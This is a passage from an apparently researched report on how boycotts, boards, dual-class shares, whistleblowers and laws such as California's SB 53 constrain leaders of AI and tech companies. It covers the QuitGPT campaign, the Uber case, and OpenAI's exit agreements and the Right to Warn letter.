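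QuitGPT's grievances soon grew to include OpenAI's deals to supply AI tools to federal agencies, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had broken down. QuitGPT said this would allow "killer robots and mass surveillance", according to Euronews (2026). Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the contract and said that it included "technical safeguards" against abuse. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) found that many people doubted this.

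QuitGPT mostly addressed users, so it is hard to say what OpenAI would have had to do to end the boycott. Changing company policy could not undo the Brockmans' donation from the previous year, and cancelling the Pentagon contract would not have answered the complaint about political money.

Claims about the campaign's size vary widely. In its first weeks, organisers said that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on the website, a number TechRadar called difficult to verify independently. On 9 March, Bhargava (2026) wrote in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* that more than 2.5 million people had chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch. In *Raving Against the Machine*, a newsletter article based on conversations with organisers, psstpsst put the number mobilised to cancel their subscriptions at over four million.

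A pledge is weak evidence of a cancellation. Signers said they had cancelled or would cancel, so the total includes people who only intended to. Some may never have paid for ChatGPT, and some may have come back a month later. Others would have left anyway because they preferred a competitor. Signing also carries no risk, so it is poor evidence of commitment. McDonnell and King cite earlier research showing that consumers are slow to change what they buy even when they support a boycott's aims.

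The revenue a company loses in a boycott also depends on how many of the people leaving were paying customers. If all 17,000 people had been paying $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI would have lost about $4 million a year. If 2.5 million subscribers had left, it would have lost $600 million a year. But most people use ChatGPT free, and deleting a free account costs OpenAI little at first.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Even if four million left, that would be 0.5 per cent of the total, which a fast-growing product can replace within weeks. A higher total after the boycott would therefore not show that it had failed, and a lower one could have other causes. Bhargava pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had reached first place in Apple's App Store. This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than a pledge, but many people who installed Claude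 may have kept ChatGPT, and others may have first heard of Claude through reports of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Better evidence would come from OpenAI's cancellation records or from card payments to the company. Researchers could then compare Democratic and Republican counties before and after the Pentagon deal, as Gillingham and colleagues did for Tesla. This comparison would still miss people who objected to the deal for reasons unrelated to party.

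King's findings suggest that the QuitGPT campaign could matter even if few people cancelled, because it attracted so much press coverage. OpenAI was not publicly traded in early 2026, so it had no daily share price for bad press to lower. Its planned share offering could change that. QuitGPT issued a new statement after reports that OpenAI had filed for the offering, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

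OpenAI had not publicly responded to the campaign when TechRadar wrote about it. Brockman's June message to staff concerned Leading the Future, a different fund from the one that had prompted the boycott. If QuitGPT contributed to his decision, its effect is impossible to separate from the pressure he faced from employees and politicians.

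## When boards remove chief executives

Bad press and lost sales threaten a chief executive's job only if the directors act on them, and directors seldom do. Between 1970 and 2006, the boards of the 500 largest US companies forced out an average of about 2 per cent of their chief executives a year, according to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired* (2011). Luke Taylor, the financial economist who calculated that figure, thought it was probably too low. He classified departures partly from press reports, and an executive who retired with six months' notice counted as leaving voluntarily, even if the directors had privately asked him to go.

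### How directors judge a chief executive

Directors have to judge a chief executive's ability from results, which also depend on luck, so they need several years to tell the two apart. Suppose that luck varies from year to year three times as much as ability varies between chief executives. After n years, a board that reasons correctly should blame the chief executive for n/(n + 9) of the average annual shortfall in profit. If profits have been $1 billion a year below expectations, that is $100 million after the first year and $250 million after the third.

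Directors could learn faster from people who work with the chief executive every day, but most of those people report to her, directly or indirectly. Directors can therefore learn things from a newspaper investigation or an employee's public complaint that they would not have heard at a board meeting.

Success gives a chief executive some protection. In 1998 the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach described the relationship between a board and its chief executive as a bargain. The board compares her with a likely replacement and dismisses her if the replacement looks better. If she looks better, the company would be worse off without her, so she can bargain for higher pay and a say in who fills empty board seats. She prefers directors who will not examine her work too closely, so the new board investigates less and takes longer to notice if she stops doing the job well.

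In this account, the board gives up some independence because it depends on the chief executive, much as Emerson's definition of power would suggest, and not because anyone acts in bad faith. Outside pressure therefore has a better chance against a new or struggling leader than against one with a long record of success.

### What it costs to dismiss one

Taylor estimated how costly dismissing a chief executive must seem to directors, given how rarely they do it. He told Knowledge at Wharton that boards behave as if a dismissal costs the company about $1.3 billion. He put the real cost at $300 million, including severance pay, recruitment fees and the disruption when other senior managers leave too. He called the remaining $1 billion entrenchment, which covers the time and stress that directors would rather avoid, the loss of a friend or business ally, and perhaps a lack of concern for shareholders.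 *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) gives a more cautious estimate of at least $200 million for the whole perceived cost, and also attributes most of it to entrenchment.

Suppose the chief executive in the example above would otherwise stay for five more years and a successor would be average. Replacing her would be worth about $500 million after one bad year, $1.25 billion after three and $1.54 billion after four. Directors who counted only the real cost of $300 million could justify dismissing her after the first year. Directors who felt a cost of $1.3 billion would wait until after the fourth.

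Taylor estimated that without entrenchment, large companies would dismiss about 13 per cent of their chief executives each year instead of 2 per cent, and shareholder value would rise by 3 per cent. Profitability would improve by only 0.5 per cent, partly because bad chief executives could still do damage before the board recognised them, and partly because companies would pay replacement costs more often. Taylor also thought fewer talented people might want the job.

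Taylor inferred these costs from how rarely boards dismiss chief executives, so his estimate includes any other reason for directors' hesitation that his model leaves out. Entrenchment was close to zero in the larger half of the companies, so the average mostly reflects the smaller ones. He suggested that this is because directors of very large companies have a higher public profile and care more about their reputations. If so, public attention makes these boards more willing to dismiss a chief executive, but he did not test that explanation.

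### What predicts a dismissal

Poor results lead boards to remove chief executives, although researchers long thought the effect was small because they counted only departures that looked forced. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, instead took the departure rate at the best-performing companies as the rate that would occur anyway, and attributed any higher rate elsewhere to worse performance. They estimated that poor performance caused between 38 and 55 per cent of all departures, about twice the share that earlier studies had classed as forced. Supposedly voluntary departures occurred at a rate of 13.7 per cent a year at the worst-performing companies and 6.8 per cent at the best, so about half of those at the worst companies would not have happened if the company had done well.

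Their results cast doubt on one piece of evidence for Hermalin and Weisbach's bargain, the apparent entrenchment of long-serving chief executives. Forced departures fall from 4.6 per cent a year in a chief executive's second year to 1.0 per cent after 17 years, but departures caused by poor performance fall much less, from 7.0 to 5.3 per cent. Much of the apparent decline arises because most classification methods assume that an older executive who leaves is retiring. Boards also respond mainly to the last three or four years of results, so a founder's successes from a decade ago protect her less than recent ones would.

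Boards also dismiss chief executives for industry downturns that the executives could hardly have caused. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. A fall in the whole industry's performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the chance that a company would dismiss its chief executive. A campaign that demands a resignation may therefore seem to succeed only because it coincided with a slump.

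Shareholders have a reason to limit their own influence over boards. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman et al., 2014) distinguishes between protecting the chief executive from the board and protecting the board from shareholders. It reports evidence that protecting the board can improve its decisions about whom to dismiss, presumably because angry investors sometimes demand the wrong dismissal.

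Kathleen Farrell and David Whidbee found in 2002 that companies were more likely to force out the chief executive when the Wall Street Journal had written more about their problems. As with boycotts, the problems themselves may explain some of this effect. Jenter and Lewellen similarly found that a smaller fall in performance was enough to end a chief executive's tenure after corporate misconduct, campaigns by activist investors or large sales by institutional shareholders. These events may have changed directors' opinion of the chief executive or merely made it harder for them to do nothing.

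Personal misconduct became a much more common reason for dismissal in the 2010s. The consulting firm PwC studied the world's 2,500 largest listed companies and found that ethical lapses accounted for 39 per cent of forced departures in 2018, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. For the first time, more chief executives were dismissed for ethical lapses than for financial performance. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, which uses a different method, put the forced share of all departures at 18.7 per cent in 2017 and 36.8 per cent in 2018, and attributed the rise partly to the MeToo movement against sexual harassment. Executives' behaviour is unlikely to have worsened that much in a year, so the rise probably reflects a change in what directors thought the public would tolerate.

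Boards do not always dismiss a chief executive after a scandal. David Larcker and Brian Tayan of Stanford collected 38 cases from 2000 to 2015 in which the press reported a chief executive's bad behaviour, such as lying about qualifications or having an affair with a subordinate. The company dismissed the chief executive in 58 per cent of them. The figure would presumably be lower if it included cases the press never reported.

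There is much less evidence on whether directors respond to staff opinion. Employees rate their chief executives on Glassdoor, a website for anonymous reviews of employers, and researchers have linked changes in a company's overall rating to its later share returns. This suggests that the reviews contain information a board could use, but it doesn't show that boards use it. A convincing test would compare companies with the same financial results but different staff ratings, and would allow for some employers encouraging contented staff to post reviews. Until several such studies agree, low ratings should not count as a sign that a chief executive is about to lose the job.

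### Uber in 2017

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, an engineer who had recently left the taxi-app company Uber, published an account of her year there. She wrote that her manager had propositioned her over company chat on her first day in his team. The personnel department told her he was a high performer and this was his first offence. She later met other women who had complained about him.

Uber's co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, ordered an inquiry within a day or so and hired the former US attorney general Eric Holder to lead it. Employees who had complained separately could now see that their experience was common and that everyone else in the company knew it too.

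More bad news followed within two weeks. Waymo, Google's sister company, accused Uber of using stolen designs for driverless cars. A video showed Kalanick berating an Uber driver who had complained about falling pay, and the New York Times revealed that Uber had used software to evade inspectors. A second law firm examined 215 complaints from staff, and by early June Uber had dismissed more than 20 people.

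On 11 June the board accepted all of Holder's recommendations, which included giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other executives but did not include dismissing him. Two days later he announced that he would take leave for an unspecified time, partly to grieve for his mother, who had died in a boating accident in May.

Five large investors wanted Kalanick to resign immediately. On 20 June two partners from one of them, the venture capital firm Benchmark, went to see him in a Chicago hotel with a letter demanding this. The five held about 40 per cent of the votes, according to the New York Times. Press reports at the time suggested that Kalanick and two allies held a majority, so he could probably have refused. He argued for several hours and then resigned, saying he did not want Uber to "be distracted with another fight".

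Kalanick's votes could not get Uber the money and senior managers it needed. The company had lost about $2.8 billion in 2016, senior managers had been leaving for months, and a public quarrel with its main backers would have made it harder to raise money and hire replacements. Kalanick also owned a large stake in Uber, so he would have lost money himself if the quarrel had damaged the company.

Fowler's post clearly led to the inquiry. Its effect on Kalanick's resignation is harder to isolate, because investors were worried about several other scandals and might have accepted his leave of absence without those scandals. Staff were also divided, and more than 1,000 signed an unsuccessful petition to bring him back. Kalanick kept his seat on the board, and Benchmark sued him in August over his power to appoint other directors. In October the board agreed to abolish the shares that carried extra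 votes. Kalanick left the board at the end of 2019 and never returned as chief executive.

### How Mark Zuckerberg outvotes Meta's other shareholders

Meta's shareholders have repeatedly voted on proposals to abolish its dual-class shares, and all have failed. The company has roughly 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 340 million Class B shares with ten. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds nearly all of the Class B shares, so he owns about 13 per cent of the company but casts about 61 per cent of the votes.

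In 2019, about 83 per cent of outside votes supported ending Facebook's dual-class structure, and about 68 per cent supported appointing an independent chair in Zuckerberg's place. Neither proposal passed, because Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes. If outside investors cast 1.8 billion votes on a proposal and 1.5 billion are in favour, 83 per cent of the outside vote supports it. Once Zuckerberg casts his 3.4 billion votes against, that support is only 29 per cent of the total. Even if every outside share voted in favour, the proposal would get only 39 per cent.

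Zuckerberg did not need a majority of the original Class B shares to reach this position. Facebook, as Meta was then called, gave these shares to several early holders before its 2012 listing, and voting power became more concentrated as early investors sold their stakes, according to Wang and Binnie's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (2026).

Kalanick also had strong voting rights, but his company was losing money and needed its investors. Meta makes large profits and can pay for most of its plans itself, so outside shareholders can't put much pressure on it by withholding money. It is more exposed to pressure from courts and governments. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders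 to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

### Who can remove the leader of an AI company

The leading US AI companies differ greatly in how much they protect their chief executives from removal. The table draws on their stock-market filings and on OpenAI's description of its own structure.

| Company and leader | Who chooses the directors | What it would take to remove the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | A majority of the board; the foundation can replace directors who refuse |
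| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | A trust elects the majority; the seven co-founders decide the rest | A majority of the board; the trust can replace the directors it elects |
| Alphabet: Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes | A majority of the board, or Page and Brin replacing directors |
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | In practice, his consent |
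| SpaceX, including xAI: Elon Musk | Musk, with about 85% of the votes | A vote of Class B holders; he holds about 94% of that class |

Pichai is the only one of the five who is a hired manager rather than a founder. Alphabet's dual-class shares leave him open to removal because they give control to Google's two founders, who both sit on the board, though neither has a majority of the votes alone.

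When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of its foundation and its company, which limits the foundation's independence as a check on him. As a non-profit, the foundation also has no shareholders who could vote out its directors. However, its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed further conditions. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned within five days. OpenAI expected to list its shares by early 2027, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), but its filing was confidential, so outsiders could not yet see what voting rights it planned to offer.

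About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). The trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But it cannot directly dismiss Amodei, its chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would.

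The seven co-founders control most other decisions. They jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the general votes, and they decide by majority how to use it. Amodei has one vote of the seven, so four other founders could outvote him. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the general votes through ordinary shares, which brings the seven to about 61 per cent if they vote together. That is about the same as Zuckerberg's share of the votes at Meta, but it doesn't let them choose most of the board. Public investors cannot elect a director unless the founders or the trust agree.

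The trust may be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees hold a separate class of shares that has no financial value but carries votes on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right, staff have a formal say in whether the trust keeps its power, which is rare in a large US company. But they could use it only alongside the founders, so it would be little help to employees in a dispute with all seven founders.

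Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, chairs the board and sits on its nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that most Nasdaq-listed companies must keep executives off that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share and the employees' voting shares disappear. The trust would then become more powerful, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need longer to change the board.

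SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, protects its leader most. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can elect a majority of the board. The company also told investors that only a vote of those holders could remove Musk as chief executive or chair. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard corporate governance specialist, told Wang and Binnie that this was uncommon. A controlling founder usually has to replace the directors to prevent a dismissal. At Meta, the directors could at least force Zuckerberg to replace them in public.

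Anthropic mainly shields its board from shareholders, which Fisman and colleagues thought could lead to better decisions. SpaceX also shields its chief executive from the board, which their findings do not support.

Shareholders would also find it hard to challenge Musk in court. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* reports that Texas law lets SpaceX block lawsuits by investors who together hold less than 3 per cent of its shares. A 3 per cent stake was worth more than $50 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation of its June 2026 offering. SpaceX also requires investors to take disputes to arbitration and forbids them to combine their claims. At Tesla, which has only one class of shares, an investor with nine shares once persuaded a court to cancel Musk's pay package, although Musk won it back on appeal. In July 2025 Musk said he wanted more control of Tesla, but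 "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

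## Whistleblowers, silence agreements and retaliation

Uber's 2017 inquiry began after a former engineer said the personnel department had done little about complaints it received. Regulators, investors and journalists often depend on people like her. They can read what a company publishes, but they need to know what to ask for before they can demand more. Employees learn much more by doing their jobs. At an AI company, they may know about a failed safety test, a security breach or a release date that left too little time for testing.

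A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to a person who might act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a journalist. Everyone at risk benefits from the report, but the whistleblower suffers most of the harm from making it, an extreme form of Olson's free-rider problem. She may lose her job, her shares and any hope of a good reference, and her employer may sue her for revealing confidential information.

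### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. All had led to shareholder lawsuits, which companies almost always settle without admitting wrongdoing. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed each alleged fraud. Managers or directors revealed 64, and the table shows who revealed the other 152.

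| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists and other media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

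The employees' true share may be higher, because a case can count as a journalist's discovery even if an employee secretly tipped the journalist off. Dyck and colleagues also credited only whoever started the disclosure. They attributed the exposure of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, whom the press usually calls the Enron whistleblower.

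Employees come forward more often when they can expect a reward. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. The government pays for much of the country's health care, so employees in that industry can often claim this reward. They revealed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Weak lawsuits were also less common in health care, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged false accusations. The Act would not reward an AI researcher who reported a dangerous but lawful product, because the government would recover no money.

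### What happens to people who speak up

Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent (about 14 of 17) said their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Writers on whistleblowing often quote this percentage despite the small number of cases. One of the 14, Jim Alderson of the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years. He eventually received $70 million under the False Claims Act.

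A larger study found a similar rate of retaliation but milder long-term effects. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, collected data on up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. According to the lawsuits, employers dismissed the whistleblower in more than a third of cases and refrained from retaliating in only 21 per cent. Of the 89 people whose careers the researchers could trace, 52 per cent moved to a job at least as good as the one they had lost or left.

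Whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower than those of similar colleagues, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, up to ten years after they blew the whistle. These amounts are approximate because they are based on estimates of income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the losses, while middle and senior managers lost little. The average whistleblower in this group could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover at least 21 years of lost income, ignoring tax and interest.

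People who sue their employer over fraud are unusual, and retaliation seems less common after ordinary complaints. CFA Institute summarises a 2011 survey in which 22 per cent of US workers who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation. Many had presumably told only a manager. Of those who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, 46 per cent gave fear of retaliation as the reason. They may have overestimated the danger or worked for worse employers.

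### Making it safer to complain

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, to test whether fear of job loss keeps workers quiet. After an increase, workers filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, which suggests that many of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

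*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, apparently an earlier abstract of the same research, estimated that complaints would increase by 36.9 per cent if a law completely protected whistleblowers from losing their jobs. That estimate goes well beyond what the researchers observed, because higher unemployment benefits only soften the loss of a job. Such benefits would also make little difference to an AI researcher with shares worth millions, who would benefit more from a guarantee that her employer could not take the shares away.

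Evidence on laws against retaliation is mixed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report accounting fraud, yet among frauds revealed by people outside management, the share revealed by employees fell from 18 to 13 per cent. Dyck and colleagues suggested that job protection is little help to employees whose colleagues shun them or whose employer goes bankrupt because of the fraud.

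However, the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent at the same time, which reduced everyone else's. Among non-auditors, the employees' share fell only from about 19 to 17 per cent, so the law may have had little effect. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* that workplace injuries fell substantially when US states banned employers from dismissing workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation.

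Companies can also encourage staff to report problems internally. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Greater use of these systems was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements over three years, according to SHRM's *Whistleblowers an early detection system*. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch argued that a large number of reports may show that managers are trying to deal with problems early, rather than that a company has many problems. But well-run companies probably attract more reports and fewer lawsuits whether or not the reporting system itself helps, so installing a hotline may not produce similar reductions.

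### Agreements that keep employees quiet

A non-disclosure agreement bars a worker from revealing certain information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the employer, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. Employers often combine the two. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) cites an earlier survey in which 57 per cent of US workers had signed a non-disclosure agreement and 88 per cent of firms used them for at least some staff.

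In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using silence agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. Sockin and colleagues used Glassdoor reviews to test whether workers then said more. They compared reviews from before and after the change, in these states and in others, and in industries where silence agreements are common and industries where they are rarer.

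Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the figures from the published version of the study. The average rating fell by about 6 per cent, mostly because of companies that already had low ratings, and mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. The researchers think workers were reporting more of their bad experiences rather than having more of them. Reviewers also wrote 6 per cent more advice to management, so the agreements had probably kept useful criticism from managers as well as from job seekers.

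The 2022 version found that reviewers became 20 per cent less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. It attributed 20 to 30 per cent of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of the agreements.

### What software engineers object to, and what they can do

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three people mentioned software putting others out of work.

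How much engineers could change depended largely on how much of the business they were questioning. One engineer reported an error in safety software for cranes and got a prompt investigation, because recent accidents had worried everyone. When the same engineer objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that would wrongly deny people insurance, his client said she didn't care and his manager threatened to fire him, so he resigned. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, thought the whole business was unethical but saw no point in telling the founders, because he would have been asking them to close the company.

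Some engineers resisted less directly. One told his managers that a system for identifying people by their faces could be biased or used for surveillance. He presented this as a practical matter, arguing that the team had too few staff, and the team switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. Others deliberately did poor work or asked for another project. Resigning sometimes stopped a project, particularly if nobody else could do the work, but one company hired a replacement. Family expenses, debts and work visas made people less willing to take risks. One interviewee had tried to organise a union alone.

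The researchers found participants through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, and people with a story to tell were more likely to respond. The sample can therefore show what kinds of concerns exist, how managers respond and why an engineer might give up, but not how common any of this is. The fact that 17 participants mentioned military work does not mean that 15 per cent of engineers object to it. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey that gives a rough idea of how common unease is. More than half of the 421 developers surveyed had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer.

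### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity, the company stock they had already earned as part of their pay. OpenAI issued this equity as "profit participation units", which staff could sell only when the company arranged a sale.

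Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, according to the New York Times, and said it made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Someone who keeps the right to speak freely at a 10 per cent risk of losing $1.7 million faces an expected loss of $170,000. Because nobody could mention the agreement, former employees could not easily find out who else had signed or objected to it.

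Sam Altman apologised the day after the article appeared. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken any back, and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from sales. Under the termination letters, people had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units, and OpenAI had given some of them only seven days to sign the exit agreement. Altman may have signed the documents without reading the relevant clauses, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

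Within days, OpenAI wrote to tell former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from the standard papers and released people from existing promises not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

The demand is the hardest part of this case to establish. Kokotajlo refused to sign and criticism followed the article, but there was no petition with a list of terms. OpenAI's actions are clearer, because hundreds of former employees could check the letters they received, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

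OpenAI may have had other reasons to drop the clauses. Altman said that the company had already been revising its exit papers for about a month. The agreements were also legally risky, since SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people from reporting possible securities violations. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the agreements on those grounds. OpenAI also competed for researchers with companies that could use the story against it. But the clauses had been in place since at least 2023, and OpenAI renounced them within a week of the article. Publicity therefore very probably constrained OpenAI's leaders, at least by speeding up the reversal and prompting them to release people who had already signed.

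The change seems to have lasted. OpenAI could still have punished critics by keeping them out of share sales, but it said in June 2024, according to CNBC, that current and former staff could sell on the same terms. There is no public report of OpenAI cancelling a critic's vested units since then.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

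They asked AI companies to commit to four principles. The table summarises how far each had become practice or law by December 2026.

| Demand | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and no use of vested pay to punish critics | Largely met at OpenAI. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce past non-disparagement agreements against people raising safety concerns. No general law requires this. |
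| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met. California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. There is no independent body for the whole industry. |
| A culture of open criticism, in which staff may discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets | Uneven and hard to verify. Some staff criticise their employers openly, but companies still decide what counts as confidential. |
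| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Not met in the United States, where no leading company appears to have promised it. EU law protects some such disclosures. |

The last demand would require the biggest concession from companies. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed, but a company that agreed to the demand would still give up control over some of its secrets and have to accept that an employee might misjudge the danger.

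Retaliation can be hard to prove, as the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner shows. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he said the company had told him that a major reason was a memo he had sent to directors about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and accused him of leaking information. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, so it matters which side the law requires to prove the reason for a dismissal.

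### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by December 2026. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects whistleblowers in many fields and has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

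| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and former staff |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws, including conduct that defeats their purpose |
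| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with power over them or power to investigate | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or managers | The employer or the authorities, and the public in some circumstances |

SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct. An employee who reasonably believes that her company is creating a catastrophic risk need not show that it broke a law. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Harm that a chatbot does to many users one at a time would probably not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activities of the federal government, so the law offers little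 protection to an engineer who objects to a legal military use.

An ordinary engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not count as a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law still protects her, as it does any employee, if she reports a suspected breach of the law. That can include some safety failures, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skips a test its framework requires may be breaking the law. But skipping a test the framework never required is probably lawful, and an engineer who reports it may have no protection.

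The federal bill would fill much of that gap because it covers failures to respond to serious dangers even if the company has broken no law, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop employers from using contracts to remove these rights. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who takes confidential information to a journalist. EU law does, if she reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent danger to the public. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but EU law may not protect her if her American employer then dismisses her.

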